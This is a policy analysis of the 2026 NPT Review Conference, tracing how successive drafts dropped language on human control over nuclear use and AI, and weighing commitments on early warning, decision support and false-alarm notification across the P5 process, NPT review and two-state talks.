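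Rev.3 appeared on Thursday 21 May, with 45 operative paragraphs instead of 93. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that Viet had removed all the explicit language on human control and the request for measures on AI. In their place, the draft listed only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" among its subjects for risk reduction.

Viet also weakened the paragraph on risk reduction. The five would now "explore voluntary measures" instead of agreeing on measures, and the text added that no single approach suits everyone. Viet removed low alert levels and data exchange from the list.

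The final text came out around midnight, at the start of the last day. Elbahtimy and other observers call it CRP.4, while the UN's press service calls it CRP.2/Rev.4. These appear to be the same document, since both accounts describe a single bracketed paragraph on Iran and the same deletions on North Korea and Ukraine. The press service's account, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026), confirms that the text omitted human control and the measures against technological risk. The item on "risks and benefits" remained.

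Viet dropped the whole paragraph, not just the mention of AI. Only a topic for discussion remained, and it mentioned neither AI nor human control.

| Draft | Human control | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 6 May, paragraph 61 | Over nuclear weapons | Work towards measures against risks such as interference in command and control; AI not named |
| Rev.1, 13 May, paragraph 60 | Over decisions to employ nuclear weapons | The same, with AI named |
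| Rev.2, 17 May, paragraph 59 | "Full and effective", over the same decisions | AI named; command and control cut; benefits added |
| Rev.3, 21 May | None | Discussions on risks and benefits |
| CRP.4, 22 May | None | Discussions on risks and benefits |

The word "informing" does not appear in the comparisons' wording of the first three drafts, and the last two drafts had no sentence on human control that could have included it. The comparisons are unofficial, so checking them against the UN's own documents might still correct a detail, but observers who read the drafts closely did not report the word either.

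The last text was also weaker on warning than the document Russia blocked in 2022, because it dropped that document's commitments on alert levels and data exchange. Both texts would have committed the five to little more than talking about emerging technologies. The UN's press service describes the last text's references to crisis communications and military contacts as "more developed" than those in the first draft. That is hard to reconcile with the first draft's wording, which already included both.

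### Was Russia the only objector?

Rauf (2026) states in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control, and that it insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) official, compared the drafts paragraph by paragraph for diplomats in Vienna.

The claim that Russia objected is credible. In the General Assembly seven months earlier, Russia had wanted talks on the subject left mainly to states with nuclear weapons, and it could object on the same grounds to a paragraph inviting all 191 parties to work out measures on AI. Rauf also has no obvious reason to single Russia out, because he blames Moscow and Washington equally for the treaty's decline and is scathing about all five powers.

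The evidence for the word "alone" is much weaker. The Arms Control Association's reports from the second and third weeks name the delegations that objected to many other paragraphs. The United States and Russia opposed a call for no first use, China resisted language on multilateral arms control, and France rejected any reference to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. On the AI paragraph, the association reports only pressure to make it stronger. Russia may still have raised an objection that the association did not think worth reporting, but the reports do not support the idea of a prominent one.

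The sources also disagree about when the AI language was cut. Rauf says it was dropped in the final text, but Elbahtimy, writing on 21 May, found it already missing from Rev.3. Elbahtimy is probably right, because his list of the main cuts between Rev.3 and the final text doesn't mention AI. If so, the paragraph was removed between 17 and 21 May, when most of the negotiation was private. Russia may have been the only state to object in the open meetings, but nobody outside the private talks can say who objected after that.

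Other governments had reasons to want the paragraph out. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that the five worked together "to methodically eliminate" specific commitments on reducing the role and number of their weapons. They also name two paragraphs that Viet dropped in the final round, apparently because of Russia, but these concerned North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Elbahtimy expected the removal to ease objections from "states", plural but unnamed, that were reluctant to accept binding limits on military AI.

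As far as the conference reports show, the United States did not publicly attack the paragraph. Its delegation focused on Iran, nuclear testing and China's build-up. On 21 May it joined France and the United Kingdom in urging all five powers to hold multilateral talks on strategic stability and to adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". China had already turned down such talks. Its director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference on 29 April that they were an attempt to shift American responsibilities onto others and that China had "no interest in them". The reports contain no Chinese objection to the AI paragraph. However, the final text omitted the call for no first use, the provision China cared about most.

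The non-nuclear-weapon states got AI into the text, and a group led by Switzerland and others had campaigned for a firmer framework on risk reduction, but they could not keep either. After the conference Ireland, speaking for the New Agenda coalition, said that it would have expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states, given how much others had shown.

The paragraph combined human control over decisions on use, which all five had already supported in one form or another, with a process in which every party to the treaty would discuss AI and try to agree on measures. The process may explain why a government would resist the paragraph, since four of the five had voted against a General Assembly resolution that called for much the same process, and China had abstained. Viet could have met any objection to the process by cutting it and keeping the language on human control.

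The conference president may have dropped the AI sentence simply to shorten the text, since he halved the number of operative paragraphs between Sunday and Thursday. The sentence was also easy to cut because each of the five nuclear-weapon states could accept it but none would fight for it, and the non-nuclear-weapon states had bigger losses to worry about. Both explanations fit the record, but so would a private Russian objection.

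### Iran, and what the failure had to do with AI

The dispute that ended the conference was visible on its first morning. The United States, supported by Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, objected to Iran's election as one of more than 30 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial role. The six countries dissociated themselves from the election but did not block it.

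The United States and Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again from the end of February 2026. The United States wanted the final document to criticise Iran by name for breaching its IAEA inspection obligations. Iran refused to be named and wanted the document to condemn the attacks. Viet's first draft had a sentence on each issue. He removed the one on the attacks, which the United States had opposed, and tried several versions of the other.

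In the last text, only the paragraph on Iran was in brackets, which usually means that delegations have not agreed. It ended with the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), Viet could have put a draft to the conference and forced the United States or Iran, depending on the wording, to object in public. He chose not to, and when reporters asked who had blocked consensus, he said no one had, because he had seen that there was no consensus and had not put the text forward.

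Iran was the immediate cause but perhaps not a sufficient one. Sethi and Samudra (2026) argue that no single state is to blame. They write that the five could present a united front and bring their allies along in the past, but that this time all sides pulled in different directions. Elbahtimy also thinks that other disputes could have blocked its adoption, and that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared much whether the document passed. Japan, South Korea and several European states were unhappy about the paragraphs removed in the final round, and many non-nuclear-weapon states were unhappy that the five would commit to so little on disarmament.

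None of these accounts lists AI among the disputes that stopped agreement. By the last day it could hardly have been one, since the text no longer mentioned it. The American representative told the closing meeting that his delegation had been prepared to join consensus on the final version. The Russian representative deeply regretted that Viet had not put that version to the conference, and the Chinese representative regretted the lack of consensus. Delegations say such things partly to avoid blame, but the remarks suggest that the omission of human control was not an obstacle for any of the three.

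The loss of the AI paragraph and the failure of the conference were thus separate events. If the United States and Iran had agreed on wording on the final afternoon, the parties would have adopted a document with no sentence on human control. Its only provision on emerging technologies would have been a suggestion that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss them.

### The sessions on national reports

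One part of Viet's text might have helped with warning systems, although he had not written it for that purpose. Under Rev.3, the parties would have questioned each of the five about its national report in a plenary session at every Review Conference. The UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. A government could have asked the United States what a human in the loop does when a warning arrives, or asked Russia whether its "decisive role" for human judgement begins before the president receives a report. Japan's foreign ministry has published a working paper to the conference with a more modest version, in which the nuclear-weapon states would report to the Preparatory Committee in 2028 and the next Review Conference would take stock.

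The final text kept the sessions but limited them to the next review cycle. Viet removed the requirement for interactive discussion and moved the sessions into a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy took to mean that outside organisations would not be admitted. Rauf complained that this removed the transparency from a measure meant to provide it. His criticism is fair as far as the public is concerned, but other governments could still have asked questions, and an official might have answered more fully in private on a subject as secret as warning.

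At the closing meeting the United States proposed saving paragraphs 37 to 43, on the review process, as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea. Russia rejected it, and China's representative said the conference could not pick out one part of a package. Viet concluded there was no consensus on this either.

The parties agreed to hold Preparatory Committee sessions in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, followed by a Review Conference in New York in 2031. The Netherlands and a group of other states had proposed a shorter cycle, with two preparatory sessions and a conference in 2030, but found little support. The parties therefore cannot put a sentence on AI into a final document before 2031.

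## Which commitments on warning and decision support either forum could carry

The five powers need not wait for the next Review Conference, since they could issue a joint text whenever all five agreed on one. Governments and experts have suggested several commitments for one forum or the other. Five questions help to compare them:

- Does the wording cover a warning that a machine produces, or only the decision to launch?
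- Could Russia and China accept it on the positions they have stated?
- Could other governments tell whether a state was keeping it?
- Does it bind the states that matter, meaning those with nuclear weapons to launch?
- Would it last longer than one five-year review cycle?

The table applies these questions to five possible commitments. States or experts have proposed the first three in some form. The last two, a rule on a second kind of sensor and a five-power duty to report false alarms, are illustrations, since nobody appears to have proposed them.

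| Commitment | Covers machine-made warnings? | Acceptable to Russia and China? | Could others check? | Whom would it bind? | Would it last? | More suitable forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five adopt the 2022 pledge | Yes, loosely | Doubtful | No | The five, politically | Probably | P5 process |
| Definitions in the P5 glossary | Only if the definitions include software | Probably, if they are loose | Nothing to check | Nobody | Yes | P5 process |
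| A passage in each national report | Yes, if the state includes it | Russia perhaps, China reluctantly | Partly | Each state, to its own account | Only if states repeat it | NPT review process |
| Human check against a second kind of sensor | Yes, directly | Unlikely | No | The five, though not all have both kinds | Doubtful in wartime | Neither; two-state talks |
| Notice of false alarms | Yes, if it covers software faults | Possibly | Partly | The five, or pairs of them | Yes, judging by 1971 | P5 process, after two-state talks |

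### The 2022 pledge, adopted by all five

Officials and experts have asked for a commitment to human control over nuclear use more often than for anything else. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, said Washington would welcome a statement by China and Russia similar to the one it had made with Britain and France. Su and colleagues think the five powers accept human control only as "an implicit norm" and should confirm it explicitly. The Arms Control Association wants them to begin negotiating a binding declaration on human control over nuclear use, along with best practices for limiting the risks of AI in nuclear systems.

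Much of this concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the 2026 conference, the leaders of Pugwash, an international network of scientists, went further in *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), asking all nuclear-armed states to ensure meaningful human control over their command systems and to give leaders more time to decide. The 2022 pledge also covers more than launch because it includes "informing", though it leaves each government to judge which actions are critical.

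Russia is unlikely to accept a commitment broader than the language on human control soon. According to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), it objected even to that language at the Review Conference because it thought the reference unnecessary. China declined the same formula in Seoul in 2024, though possibly because of who had written it.

The P5 process is the better place to try, since the five could issue the sentence as their own, without the 2022 paper's condemnation of Russia. A Review Conference could then welcome it. A statement by the leaders could also last. In Shenzhen in November 2026, three of the five repeated the main sentence of the five's January 2022 declaration, although the American president had changed since then.

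However, outsiders could not check whether a state kept the promise. Su and colleagues quote experts who think such commitments give "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a framework to enforce them. That judgment is too harsh if the alternative is no promise at all, because a government that agrees to "informing" at least concedes that others may ask about its warning software.

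### Definitions in the glossary

Participants in the Geneva roundtable of December 2023 wanted the five powers to compare their AI terminology. The P5 glossary is the obvious place to record the results. Russia has complained that nobody has defined human control, and China led the glossary's working group, so neither could easily dismiss the task.

The work would begin with defining the terms. Shanahan explains that American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Situation monitoring includes collecting and assessing information on forces and events worldwide, far more than watching for missiles. An American delegate could therefore treat an intelligence model that counts Russian bombers as part of the warning chain, while a Chinese delegate using the narrower Chinese term might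 leave out even the radar.

All five powers would probably resist an ambitious definition of human control, which would turn the broad reading of the 2022 pledge into an agreed standard. Russia rejects wording that others could use to judge its conduct, and the three Western powers presented their pledge as existing policy. The five would easily accept a definition that required only that a person take part, but it would change nothing.

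The glossary has no legal or political force, but the five have maintained it, expanding it in 2022, and a later commitment could borrow its terms. A Review Conference is a poor place to draft definitions because 191 parties would be negotiating terms that most of them would never have to apply.

### A passage in each national report

Saltini proposed in 2023 that the five describe in their national reports how they manage the risks of AI. Kimball proposes that military officials from the nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on their safeguards, with independent audits. Audits seem much less feasible than reports, because an auditor would need access to some of a state's most secret systems.

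A useful passage need not reveal what a sensor can detect. It could answer a few questions:

- Does machine learning help to classify possible attacks?
- Who may reject its output?
- Must a second kind of sensor confirm a warning?
- Has an office outside the warning command tested the software?

For decision support, a state could report whether it has a rule, like one Shanahan recommends, that staff must disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. It could also report what it requires of contractors because, as Haneen Khalid notes in the Pugwash collection, governments often buy a system after private developers have settled its main design choices.

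Governments have already published statements of this kind. According to Su and colleagues, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in February 2025, the British defence ministry answered that research was under way to "identify, understand, and mitigate against risks of AI in sensitive applications". The answer is vague, but a British diplomat could copy it into a national report, and other governments could then ask what the research had found.

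A state can report without any other state's agreement, so France could include the passage in 2028 even if China refused. A working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) contains a request for the nuclear-weapon states to report to the Preparatory Committee that year, which would be a natural occasion. The five could add a common heading through the P5 process, as they did for other subjects in 2014.

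Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls serious engagement with transparency proposals "low-hanging fruit", but also describes how the nuclear-weapon states removed even mild requests for transparency from the 2026 draft. These states would give up little by agreeing, but they seem more worried about the precedent. China might therefore go no further than a sentence of its own choosing, and Russia might repeat its phrase about the decisive role of human judgement. Readers could not verify either statement but could compare it with the next report.

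### A human check against a second kind of sensor

Under this rule, people would have to check any machine assessment against a different kind of sensor before it could reach a leader as an attack warning. American procedure is already similar, since it requires detection by two independent systems before an alert. Kimball has proposed talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, but does not mention a second sensor.

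This commitment would constrain a faulty classifier most directly of the five. It would have applied to the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when a radar alarm reached President Yeltsin although Russia's satellites showed no attack, but not to the alarms of 1980 and 1983, which as far as is known never reached a national leader. A version meant to stop bomber crews from starting their engines would have to apply lower in the chain.

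Requiring two warning systems to agree would reduce false warnings but increase missed attacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a satellite system and a radar system each mistake one harmless event in a hundred for an attack and each miss one real attack in a hundred. If they fail independently, requiring both cuts false warnings to one harmless event in 10,000 but roughly doubles missed attacks, to about two in a hundred. A government that fears losing its forces in a surprise attack may care more about the missed attacks. Su and colleagues expect the fear of missing a stealthy or very fast strike to drive states to put more AI into warning.

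The benefit also disappears if the systems do not fail independently. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), warned that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites could raise the risk of accidental error. If one model merges the satellite and radar data, a single fault can make both show the same false attack. The people doing the check would have to see the second sensor's data before the model processed it.

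Governments would refuse mainly because of the time the rule would take. Ground radars detect a missile much later than satellites do, so officers following the rule would hold back a satellite report for about half of an intercontinental missile's flight. If a submarine fired the missile from nearby, they might have no time left. The rule could let them tell a leader about an "unconfirmed detection", but a president woken at night might not distinguish that from a confirmed one.

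Some states could not comply on their own. Britain relies on American data, and France has had no operational warning satellites. In a war, an enemy might destroy one kind of sensor first, as the damage to Russia's radar near Armavir in 2024 suggests. Every military would therefore want an exception for those conditions, which are also when a false alarm is most dangerous.

These details are too secret for a Review Conference and probably for the P5 process as well. Two states that knew each other's systems fairly well might manage a limited version. Russia could use the rule to explain what its doctrine means by "reliable data", though it has opposed the term "reliability" in international agreements on military AI.

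### Notice of false alarms

The 1971 American–Soviet agreement requires each side to notify the other immediately of certain alarms. Its wording covers detected objects but seems to omit software errors, and a five-power version would need to cover both. The nearest recent proposals differ somewhat from this. The Federation of American Scientists lists incident reporting among its options, but for an exchange among American agencies, AI developers, laboratories and outside experts. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines between pairs of states for AI-related operations.

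A state could give two kinds of notice. In an urgent notice, it might explain that a computer had raised an alarm, that officers believed the alarm was false, and that the aircraft now warming up were no threat. This could keep the other side from reacting to those preparations. A notice after the event would mainly help states learn from false alarms. Once a year, a government might report how many had gone beyond the duty officers and whether software had caused them. Figures for American warning conferences around 1980 are already public, so such a count need not stay secret forever.

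States could include the annual count of false alarms in their national reports, but it might be misleading. A state with sensitive satellites would probably record more false alarms than one with few sensors and would look more dangerous, when it might only be detecting more. A state that reported none might have excellent software, keep poor records or be hiding its false alarms.

Russia could build on its 1971 duty to the United States, which still stands, and China on its practice of announcing missile launches to Russia and the three-power crisis channel it proposed in Shenzhen. But reporting an alarm reveals more about a warning system than announcing a launch does. Viet cut a call for agreements on notification and data exchange from the 2026 draft between its second and third revisions, which suggests that someone objected even to this general language.

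The five powers could use the P5 process to agree on a format and a threshold for notifications, and a Review Conference could encourage their use. Urgent notifications would have to go directly between capitals. A duty to notify could last, since the 1971 US-Soviet agreement has no end date and has outlasted the Soviet Union. But nobody has published evidence that either side ever gave notice under that agreement, so outsiders could confirm only that the channel existed.

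### Restoring "informing" to the 2026 paragraph

Under the second revision of the 2026 draft (Rev.2), the conference would have called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over decisions to employ nuclear weapons, and for discussions among all parties aimed at agreeing measures on the risks of AI. If a delegation proposed adding "and over all actions critical to informing and executing them" after the reference to decisions, each of the five powers could object on the basis of its own record.

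The United States could not easily object to "informing", since it promised in its own 2026 report to keep a human in the loop for informing the president's decisions. It could object to "full and effective", because American software raises alerts without waiting for a person, and to the discussions, because it opposes international processes that might regulate AI. It has also complained that UN texts neglect the benefits of AI. A drafter could offer to drop "full and effective", leave the discussions to the five powers, and mention clearer warning as one of those benefits. Only the mention of clearer warning would strengthen the connection with early warning, and non-nuclear-weapon states might dislike it.

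Britain accepted the added words in 2022, so any objection would have to be practical. It could argue that it relies on the American network and cannot promise human control over another country's sensors. But Britain can control what its own officers do with the data, and it made the same promise in 2022 under the same conditions. Su and colleagues report that Britain has said human involvement in weapons in general will vary with the capability and the context. The word "critical" already allows for that variation.

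France might notice that the Rev.2 phrase omits the word "sovereign", which the 2022 pledge uses to describe decisions. At the conference, France and Russia objected to wording that would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context", according to the Arms Control Association. The other parties would give up little by restoring "sovereign", since nobody had proposed that the conference take part in a launch decision. A general reference to the security context would be a worse concession, because a state could use it to excuse almost anything in a crisis.

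Russia has the most possible objections. It called the reference to human control unnecessary, says human control has no agreed definition, and wants nuclear-armed states to lead any talks. During the 2026 debate, its delegation found the word "norm" too abstract in a paragraph on nuclear testing. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which is reassuring for now but does not rule it out later.

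A drafter could answer Russia in its own words by writing that human judgement has a "decisive role" in nuclear decisions and in assessing the information behind them. If Russia called the sentence unnecessary, the drafter could reply that a state that already behaves this way gives up nothing by saying so. Russia might answer, probably rightly, that other governments would then demand proof. Its backup command system, Perimeter, would be an awkward subject because the bunker crew would depend almost entirely on sensors. The drafter could therefore leave out any duty to report, but other states could not then check the commitment.

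In 2024 China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but declined the wider formula. It could object that the added words come from three rivals, that they invite questions about its new warning network, and that any text on nuclear risk should start with no first use. The drafter could address the first objection by replacing "informing" with "the information on which such decisions rest", a phrase not associated with any state. The objection about no first use is harder to meet because the United States and Russia opposed that policy in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, China suggested it was open to changes in the paragraph on no first use, so a weaker sentence noting its proposal might have been enough.

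Given these replies, the nuclear-weapon states might affirm the decisive role of human judgement and control, both in sovereign decisions to employ nuclear weapons and in assessing the information behind those decisions. The five would discuss among themselves how to apply this. The wording still covers warning. Each of the five has accepted something close to most of its parts, but Russia and China have not accepted the part on information.

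Under this version, the non-nuclear-weapon states would lose the discussions among all parties and get no way to check the promise. A sentence on human control had unusually wide support among them in 2026. Sethi and Samudra list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea as supporters, and Cambodia stressed that no one can delegate the decision to an automated system. Some of these governments might reasonably ask why they should spend four weeks in New York to welcome the five's description of their own policies.

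### Why use these forums at all

The P5 process is the only standing dialogue on nuclear matters that includes all five recognised powers. The Shenzhen meeting left out Britain and France, whose missiles Russian officers must watch for. A five-power text on false alarms would cover those missiles.

Chatham House considers the process crucial to even modest steps on doctrine, new technologies and crisis communication, although it admits that the dialogue has stalled. The Arms Control Association calls the process "underperforming" and does not see how the American proposal for strategic stability talks among the same five states differs from it. As far as anyone can tell, the five governments have not discussed AI as a separate item, so the process has not yet failed on the subject, but they could have discussed it at any meeting since 2023 if they had wanted to.

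The NPT adds regular conferences at which the other parties expect the nuclear-weapon states to report, and can question them and quote their old commitments. In Rev.3 of the 2026 draft, the parties would "decide" on their actions and cite the decisions of 1995, which Elbahtimy reads as an attempt to give the text firmer standing. But states do not necessarily comply with long-standing commitments. Cesar Jaramillo, who sits on Pugwash's council, writes that the 2010 action plan has become "less a roadmap than a relic", invoked symbolically and rarely used to assess performance.

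Bad relations do not always prevent agreement. Chatham House recalls the 1985 Review Conference, when arsenals were near their Cold War height and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor four years earlier, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus. The example is encouraging but limited, because in 1985 the two governments could persuade most of the others and were not negotiating over the software in their warning systems.

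### One veto, four absent states and the disarmament objection

A single determined state can block agreement in either forum. In May 2026 the NPT parties could not keep even the paragraphs on their own procedures, because Russia, China and Iran refused. A sentence on early warning could win every delegation's support and still be dropped because two governments disagreed about Iran or Ukraine. This is a strong argument against making a Review Conference the first place to agree on anything about warning, but a weaker one against using the conference to welcome something the five powers have already agreed on.

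India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside both forums, and no wording can bring them in. Open endorsement at a summit has done better. Pakistan signed the Seoul Blueprint, which covers warning, and so supports it at least on paper, while Russia and China have not signed. Su and colleagues note Pakistan's signature and suggest that the military AI summits and the American-initiated dialogue Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament could develop ideas first and then pass them to the five powers.

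Some non-nuclear governments object for another reason, fearing that rules for handling nuclear weapons safely make the weapons look acceptable. Su and colleagues report that officials from such states said in private that a promise of human control might seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2023 these officials' doubts led the United States, which was seeking support for a political declaration on military AI, to leave out a sentence on human control in nuclear decisions. According to Shanahan, the sentence in the original draft had included the words "informing and executing", and the published version does not mention nuclear weapons at all. So in this case states without nuclear weapons resisted the wording on nuclear warning.

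According to Sethi and Samudra, the New Agenda coalition objected in 2026 when the final draft replaced nuclear risk reduction, which early drafts had treated as a step towards elimination, with "strategic risk reduction". The coalition feared that the nuclear-weapon states would make disarmament conditional on a stable security environment and then say the environment was not stable enough. Jaramillo thinks risk reduction is valuable but may become a substitute for disarmament, because it lets nuclear-armed states look responsible while keeping their arsenals.

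This worry has a long history, and it is a fair reason to reject a text that offers risk reduction instead of disarmament, but a weaker reason to reject a sentence on false alarms. A mistaken launch would kill people in countries that oppose nuclear weapons as well as in those that have them, and disarmament will take many years even if it begins soon. Many non-nuclear governments evidently agree, since they asked for stronger AI wording in 2026. A drafter could meet the objection by copying the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which demands human control until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, though the nuclear-weapon states might then object to the mention of elimination.

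### Do two-state talks work better?

Two governments have fewer positions to reconcile, and they can bargain in secret. The strongest evidence for two-state talks is that they produced the detailed duties on warning: notice of alarms in 1971 and the plan for a joint data centre in 2000. China's first clear commitment to human control over nuclear use also came from a meeting of two presidents, in Lima. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapon systems when they met in September 2026.

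Other two-state efforts have been less successful. The joint data centre never opened, and in 2024 China and Russia stayed out of arms control talks with the United States because of disputes over Taiwan and Ukraine respectively. A third country cannot veto two-state talks, but either participant can end them, and any other dispute between the two can disrupt them.

Talks between two governments have not produced a broader promise about AI either. The sentence agreed in Lima covers only the decision to launch. The wording that includes "informing" reaches further into the warning chain, but it came from three governments and then won wider support in Seoul.

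Two-state talks therefore seem better suited to duties that require detailed knowledge of the other side's sensors, such as notice of false alarms. They offer no obvious advantage for a shared vocabulary or for national reports, which are more useful when all five take part. A commitment can also start between pairs of states and spread to all five, as de-targeting did. A duty to explain false alarms could spread in the same way, though it would take longer, because a government has to admit a mistake every time it reports an alarm, while new targeting needs only a brief announcement.
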